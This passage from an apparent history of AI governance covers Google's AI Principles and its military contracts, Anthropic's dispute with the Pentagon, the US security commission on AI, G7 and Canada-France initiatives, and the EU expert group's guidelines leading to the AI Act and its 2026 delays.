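The principles had their clearest public test in October 2018, when Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. The second reason makes it hard to tell how much the principles influenced the decision. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and in December 2022 chose Google as one of four companies for its replacement.

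In March 2019 Google announced an external advisory council of eight people. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Others objected to a member who ran a drone company. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it. From then on, Google alone judged whether it was following its AI Principles.

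### The end of the list, and the Gemini contract

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the four exclusions. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In the new principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch replied that a leading company had abandoned limits it had set for itself when they were most needed, and that this showed why voluntary principles cannot replace law.

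In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contract documents, which The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Under the contract, the models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts consulted for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought this wording imposed no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, added that Google would have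 to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use.

The case for such terms is that elected lawmakers, not suppliers, should set the limits, but the law has gaps. American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers, and experts told Nolan that analysing it with AI could amount to mass surveillance. However, Google's old list might not have prevented the deal. A general model such as Gemini has no principal purpose, let alone one of injuring people, so only the word "implementation" or the surveillance clause could have ruled out the deal.

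Employees protested again, with much less effect. An open letter gathered close to 600 signatures, and later about a thousand. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

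Several researchers left Google DeepMind. Alex Turner, who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed". Sofia Liguori resigned in October 2026 over contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had stopped work the day after the April announcement. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned the same month, told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI and could see little of it. Google responded that it reviews public contracts consistently against its policies and principles, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

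### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts barred customers from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, and it refused. In March he designated the company a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its products removed within 180 days.

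Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated basic rights. Its critics in the Pentagon worried about depending on a supplier that might interfere in an operation. Officials cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The company suggested that the officials had misunderstood the episode, and said it had no remote "kill switch".

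On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld one designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 procurement law covering the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever, and that good intentions don't matter under the statute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same label.

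Her warning is hard to dismiss. The Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, but a designation also keeps Anthropic's products out of its contractors' work. Anthropic put its losses in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In August, however, a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law as retaliation for the company's views. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court probably would.

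Four days after the ruling, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could provide the outside check that Google's principles lacked after 2019. But no court enforces the accord, and a company could abandon it as easily as Google abandoned its list.

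### How Congress created the security commission

Two weeks after Google's part in Maven became public, Elise Stefanik, a Republican congresswoman, introduced the *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill proposed a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) with 11 members and up to $10 million from defence funds. The commission would study how the United States could advance AI to meet its security needs and keep a technological advantage. It would also examine talent, data, foreign investment, ethics, and the risk that military AI could break the laws of war or escalate a conflict. Its first report would be due within 180 days, followed by a full report each year.

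Congress put a version of Stefanik's bill into section 1051 of the defence authorisation act that Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The act kept the $10 million but raised the commission's membership to 15, the number in a U.S. Senate bill. The defence secretary chose two members, the commerce secretary chose one, and the leading Republicans and Democrats on six congressional committees chose the other 12. Stefanik's bill had mentioned the ethics of future uses of AI in general, but according to a summary by Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), the act covered ethics only in national security and defence. In its planning papers, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020) scheduled its final report for October 2020, but Congress later extended the deadline.

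Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, became chairman, and Robert Work, who had founded Maven, became vice-chairman. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* noted that Schmidt was still a technical adviser to Google's parent company. Other members came from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, all of which sold or hoped to sell computing to the government. Critics objected that such people would profit if the government bought more AI. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI companies while he was chairman, and his spokesman replied that he had followed the disclosure rules. Defenders could add that few people outside the industry knew the technology well, and that the commission could only make recommendations. These arguments explain why Congress accepted the conflict of interest, though they do not remove it.

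The commission also met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued it in 2019 for access to its records and meetings. The government argued that the open-meetings law did not apply, and the commissioners, who handled classified material, pointed to the reports they published. A federal judge ruled in December 2019 that the commission had to answer requests for records, and in June 2020 that it had to open its meetings too. The commission then held public sessions, but it had already done much of its work.

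### What the commission recommended

The commissioners published their final report, of more than 700 pages, on 1 March 2021. They concluded that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They wanted the military ready to use AI throughout its work by 2025, non-defence research spending doubled annually to reach $32 billion in 2026, and American chipmaking kept at least two generations ahead of China's. They also proposed a national academy to train digital staff for the government, and easier immigration for skilled people.

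The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because they doubted that anyone could verify one or that Russia and China would comply. They wanted the United States to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigned for a ban, called the report frightening and said that it could spread weapons that choose whom to kill. The commissioners' doubt was reasonable, since Dafoe had also named verification as a major obstacle to agreements on AI, but it was a weak argument for building such weapons quickly. The emphasis on beating China also added to the race dynamics that Dafoe had warned about.

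Several of the recommendations became policy. Congress subsidised chip factories in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, and that October the government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The commission wasn't solely responsible for the subsidies, which the industry and many members of Congress had wanted before its report came out. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the shared computing service for researchers that the commission had backed. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Congress did not create the digital academy, and federal research spending stayed far below $32 billion.

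## The G7 statement, the EU expert group and the Coordinated Plan, April to December 2018

The European Commission, the EU's executive, also worried about falling behind in AI, but it tied its investment plans to a promise of rules. It published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) on 25 April, a month after Villani had called for a European strategy. The document aimed to increase investment, prepare for changes in work and society, and establish an ethical and legal framework.

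The Commission put investment first because Europe was far behind Asia and North America. It cited estimates that private investors had put €2.4–3.2 billion into AI in Europe in 2016, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. It wanted public and private investment in the EU, which was about €4–5 billion in 2017, to total €20 billion from 2018 to 2020 and then exceed €20 billion every year for a decade. The Commission offered €1.5 billion from its own research budget over the first three years. Governments and companies would have to provide nearly all the rest, and the Commission could not compel them to.

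The Commission also had little power over the second aim. It expected AI to hit lower-skilled jobs harder than earlier digital technology, which had mostly automated middle-skilled ones. But member states run their own schools and labour policies, so the Commission could offer little beyond retraining money, traineeships and forecasts of the skills employers would need.

The third aim eventually led to the EU's AI Act. The Commission promised ethics guidelines by the end of the year and a review of the law on product safety and liability. It wrote that self-regulation could provide "a first set of benchmarks", but that public authorities had to make sure the legal rules protected fundamental rights. The Commission left open whether an AI law was needed, while nine days earlier the House of Lords committee had advised against one for the time being.

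### Charlevoix and the Global Partnership on AI

On 9 June 2018 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* at a summit in Quebec. Its 12 commitments include promoting "human-centric AI" and its commercial use, supporting research that earns public trust, retraining workers, helping small companies adopt AI, and protecting personal data. Six of the 12 mention women or gender equality, a theme of Canada's G7 presidency. In the last, on trade, the leaders opposed forced technology transfer, unjustified rules on keeping data within a country, and compulsory disclosure of source code, all practices that Western companies complained about in China.

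Most of the commitments begin with verbs such as "support", "encourage" and "facilitate", so it is hard to say what would count as breaking one. The leaders named no sums of money or deadlines, and they set up no body to check on progress. They also left out military AI, although Google had published its AI Principles two days earlier after a dispute over it. On security, they asked for voluntary codes of conduct. Nothing in the text was enforceable, and President Trump showed how little G7 texts bind governments when he withdrew his support for the summit's main communiqué within hours of leaving.

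A smaller agreement, between Canada and France, had more lasting results. On 7 June, the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Global Affairs Canada, 2018) called for an international study group of experts from government, science, industry and civil society. The group was to work independently, with a small permanent staff, and assess what AI could do and how it would affect people. Supporters compared the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments.

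Canada and France presented their plan for the panel on 6 December, at the G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Montreal. One of the conference's discussion papers, *The Future of Work* (2018), is an example of what such a panel might have produced. It argued that AI was advancing unevenly across kinds of work, that it was changing what jobs involved and where they were done, and that the public often misjudged how ready the technology was.

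The United States resisted the panel at first because officials feared it would lead to heavy regulation. It changed its position in 2020, after officials had come to see the project as a way for democracies to counter China. That June, 14 countries and the EU launched the Global Partnership on AI, with a secretariat at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its experts worked more on practical projects, in areas such as data governance and the future of work, than on assessing the state of the science. In July 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's AI programme, forming a partnership of 44 members. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, is now the closest thing to the panel that Canada and France had described.

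### The EU expert group and its guidelines

In March 2018 the Commission invited applications to join an expert group on AI and received nearly 500. It announced the 52 members on 14 June in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The group would first write ethics guidelines for organisations that build or use AI, and then recommend policies and investments to the EU and its member states. Anyone could comment on the group's work through the AI Alliance, an online forum.

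The choice of members caused much of the later trouble. In *AI at the service of society* (2019), Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, one of only four philosophers in the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, also counted the lobbying associations as industry, which brought the industry total to 26 of the 52 members. The digital rights group Access Now, which had a member in the group, complained in *Laying down the law on AI* that business had a majority. This was a slight overstatement, since business was the largest bloc by either count but held no more than half the seats.

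The Commission included so many companies partly because the guidelines would be voluntary and would achieve nothing unless companies were willing to follow them. Engineers also knew which demands were practical. Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the group for the Commission, added in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the group decided by consensus, so no bloc could impose its views. Her argument is sound but incomplete, because under consensus a bloc that opposes a firm prohibition can have it removed by refusing to agree.

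The group published its draft on 18 December 2018, less than six months after its first meeting. More than 500 people and organisations commented over the next six weeks. Some objected that the draft blurred the difference between ethics and law, which might let companies treat legal duties as optional, so a small legal team reviewed the text. In the draft, "trustworthy AI" had two parts: an ethical purpose, which included respect for the law, and technical robustness. The final version, published on 8 April 2019, made lawfulness a separate requirement, so AI had to be lawful, ethical and robust. The experts also stated that they did not intend the guidelines to replace or deter regulation.

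They based the guidelines on four principles, drawn from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. A fifth principle in the draft, that AI should do good, had been controversial and did not survive. The group condensed ten requirements in the draft to six by merging overlapping ones, such as robustness with safety, and added a new one on society and the environment. The resulting seven were:

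1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices about an AI system and supervise it.
2. Technical robustness and safety: it resists attacks, works reliably and has a fallback if something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: its developers protect personal data and check the quality of the data they use.
4. Transparency: others can trace how it reached a decision, get an explanation, and know that they are dealing with a machine.
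5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with different abilities.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: its developers consider its effects on democracy, social life and the environment.
7. Accountability: others can audit it, and people it harms can get redress.

The requirements can conflict. For example, a system whose decisions are easy to explain may be less accurate than an opaque one. The experts asked developers to weigh such conflicts openly and record their reasoning. They said a system should not go ahead in its current form if there was no ethically acceptable compromise. They also wrote a list of practical questions for each requirement. Organisations tested the list in the second half of 2019, and the group published a revised version in July 2020.

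### The "ethics washing" dispute

Metzinger attacked the guidelines on the day they appeared, although he had signed them. He and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, had been responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They had held workshops and proposed several, including autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. According to Klöver and Fanta, industry members pressed to remove the term "red lines" and the word "non-negotiable". Neither is in the final text, where the same uses appear as "critical concerns".

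Metzinger called this ethics washing, which he defined as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He described the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He also thought that "trustworthy AI" was conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy, and that reliable AI would make a dishonest company more effective at being dishonest. The experts had tried to answer this objection by writing that the term covered the people and organisations around a system as well as the system itself.

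The account of how the red lines disappeared comes largely from two critics, Metzinger and Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC. Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she praised the group's diversity and said that testing the guidelines in practice would help to "avoid unforeseen consequences of policy making". The change in wording is documented, but the motive is harder to establish, and a company could have opposed the bans because it honestly thought them too broad.

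The group divided differently over another deletion. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including the possibility that AI systems might become far more intelligent, conscious or independent of human control. The strongest opposition came from two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who, according to Klöver and Fanta, threatened to leave if the section stayed. It shrank to a footnote, in which the experts recorded that some of them took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. The mathematician Olle Häggström was not a member but had helped Metzinger with some of the unsuccessful drafting. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment with the result.

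Members who defended the guidelines saw them as preparation for law. Floridi, in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, argued that ethics can help lawmakers write new rules, guide people where no rules exist yet, and ask for more than the law requires. He compared the law to the rules of a game, which don't tell anyone how to play well. Hasselbalch, in *A human centric approach to AI*, insisted that ethics does not replace law, and that citizen scoring and autonomous weapons needed regulation, not guidelines. Access Now agreed with Metzinger about the missing red lines, but expected lawmakers to find it easier to turn the principles into regulation because the experts had based them on rights already protected by EU law.

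Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject but complained that they had no force. The group partly answered this complaint in its second report, in June 2019. The experts spoke out against mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the rating of citizens, according to Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues*. They also asked the EU to consider binding requirements for systems that significantly affect people's lives, including advance checks and records that an auditor could follow.

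The strongest form of the charge, that the debate would replace regulation, has proved wrong. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised legislation in July 2019, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The charge of delay has more merit, although a delay of some months is much less than Metzinger had feared. The group had suspended its work on legislation in November 2018 because the guidelines were running late, which suited companies that wanted no new law. When the Commission published a preliminary paper on regulation in February 2020, Metzinger and another ethicist in the group, Mark Coeckelbergh, thought the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

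### The Coordinated Plan and what became of the money

While the expert group was finishing its draft, the Commission and the member states agreed on how to pursue the investment target. Under the Coordinated Plan of 7 December 2018, they committed to around 70 joint actions, such as linking research centres, building sites where companies could test AI products, and sharing data across borders. Each member state was to publish a national strategy by mid-2019. The Commission wanted Europe to become "the world-leading region" for advanced, ethical and secure AI, and kept the target of €20 billion a year in public and private money for the decade after 2020.

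The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, reported in May 2024 that the EU's AI efforts had achieved little. The auditors cited estimates that the gap in AI investment between the United States and the EU more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion. The Commission had increased its own research spending but had not attracted much more private money. Test sites, shared data and other common facilities had been slow to start. Only 10 member states met the deadline for a national strategy, and four still had none at the end of 2023, according to Notícias ao Minuto's *Tribunal de Contas Europeu alerta UE que pode perder corrida à IA*.

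The €20 billion annual target was part of the problem, because nobody had settled how much each government would contribute and the Commission had no proper system for tracking the results. The Commission planned to spend €1 billion a year from 2021, or 5% of the target, so the EU could miss the target by a wide margin even if the Commission kept its promise. Science|Business reported in *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) that the EU initially fell €600 million short of its planned spending because its main research programme started late.

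The Commission replied that the AI Act, which the auditors had not examined, is an incentive to develop AI. It argued that customers will buy more AI if they trust it. Companies that complain about the cost of compliance think the opposite, and there is little evidence either way because the Act's main duties do not yet apply. In February 2025 the Commission announced a much larger target of €200 billion, which again depends mostly on private investors.

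### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, lending and marking exams. It also requires disclosure of chatbots and AI-generated images, and leaves most other systems alone. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Companies that break a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

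Lawmakers took up most of the red lines that the expert group had dropped, though often in a weaker form.

| Red line proposed in the expert group | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Article 5 bans scoring that leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life |
| Identifying people by their faces | Article 5 bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and suspects in serious crimes |
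| AI that conceals what it is | Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | None, because Article 2 exempts military uses |

The seven requirements had a more direct influence. The preamble to the Act lists all of them and credits the expert group, and several became legal duties for high-risk systems. In 2019 the experts asked developers to make human oversight possible. Under Article 14, the developer of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, must design it so that a person can understand its limits, overrule its rankings and stop it, and the employer must assign this oversight to someone with the right training. The requirement on data governance became Article 10, under which the developer must use data that represent the relevant people well enough and look for biases that could lead to discrimination.

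The requirement on society and the environment mostly stayed voluntary. Article 95 only encourages codes of conduct on matters such as energy use, although the makers of general-purpose models must document how much energy those models consume. The Act is also narrower than the guidelines, which were meant for every AI system. In most high-risk fields, the developer checks its own compliance instead of undergoing the independent audits that Villani wanted.

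After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, EU lawmakers returned to the long-term risks that the experts had reduced to a footnote. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The preamble mentions models that escape human control or copy themselves. On this point, the law is closer to Metzinger's position than to that of the 2019 majority, which included Floridi and Dignum.

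In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, and in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on amendments. The table shows the resulting timetable.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5 | February 2025 | Apply |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Apply; the Commission gained the power to fine companies in August 2026 |
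| Openness about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Apply |
| Hidden marks in AI-generated content | August 2026 | Apply; systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | Not in the original Act | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | Delayed to December 2027 |
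| High-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts | August 2027 | Delayed to August 2028 |

The delay therefore affects the articles that came most directly from the seven requirements. The bans and the rules on powerful models, subjects the experts had softened or cut, already apply. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Article 10, for instance, requires data to be "sufficiently representative", and a company cannot easily prove it complies until someone has specified how to measure that. Rights groups replied that the Commission was giving in to industry and weakening protections before anyone had tried them.

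The delay will also have effects after 2027, because the Act generally covers a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy an applicant-ranking program in 2027 and keep using it for years without its developer having to meet Articles 10 and 14.
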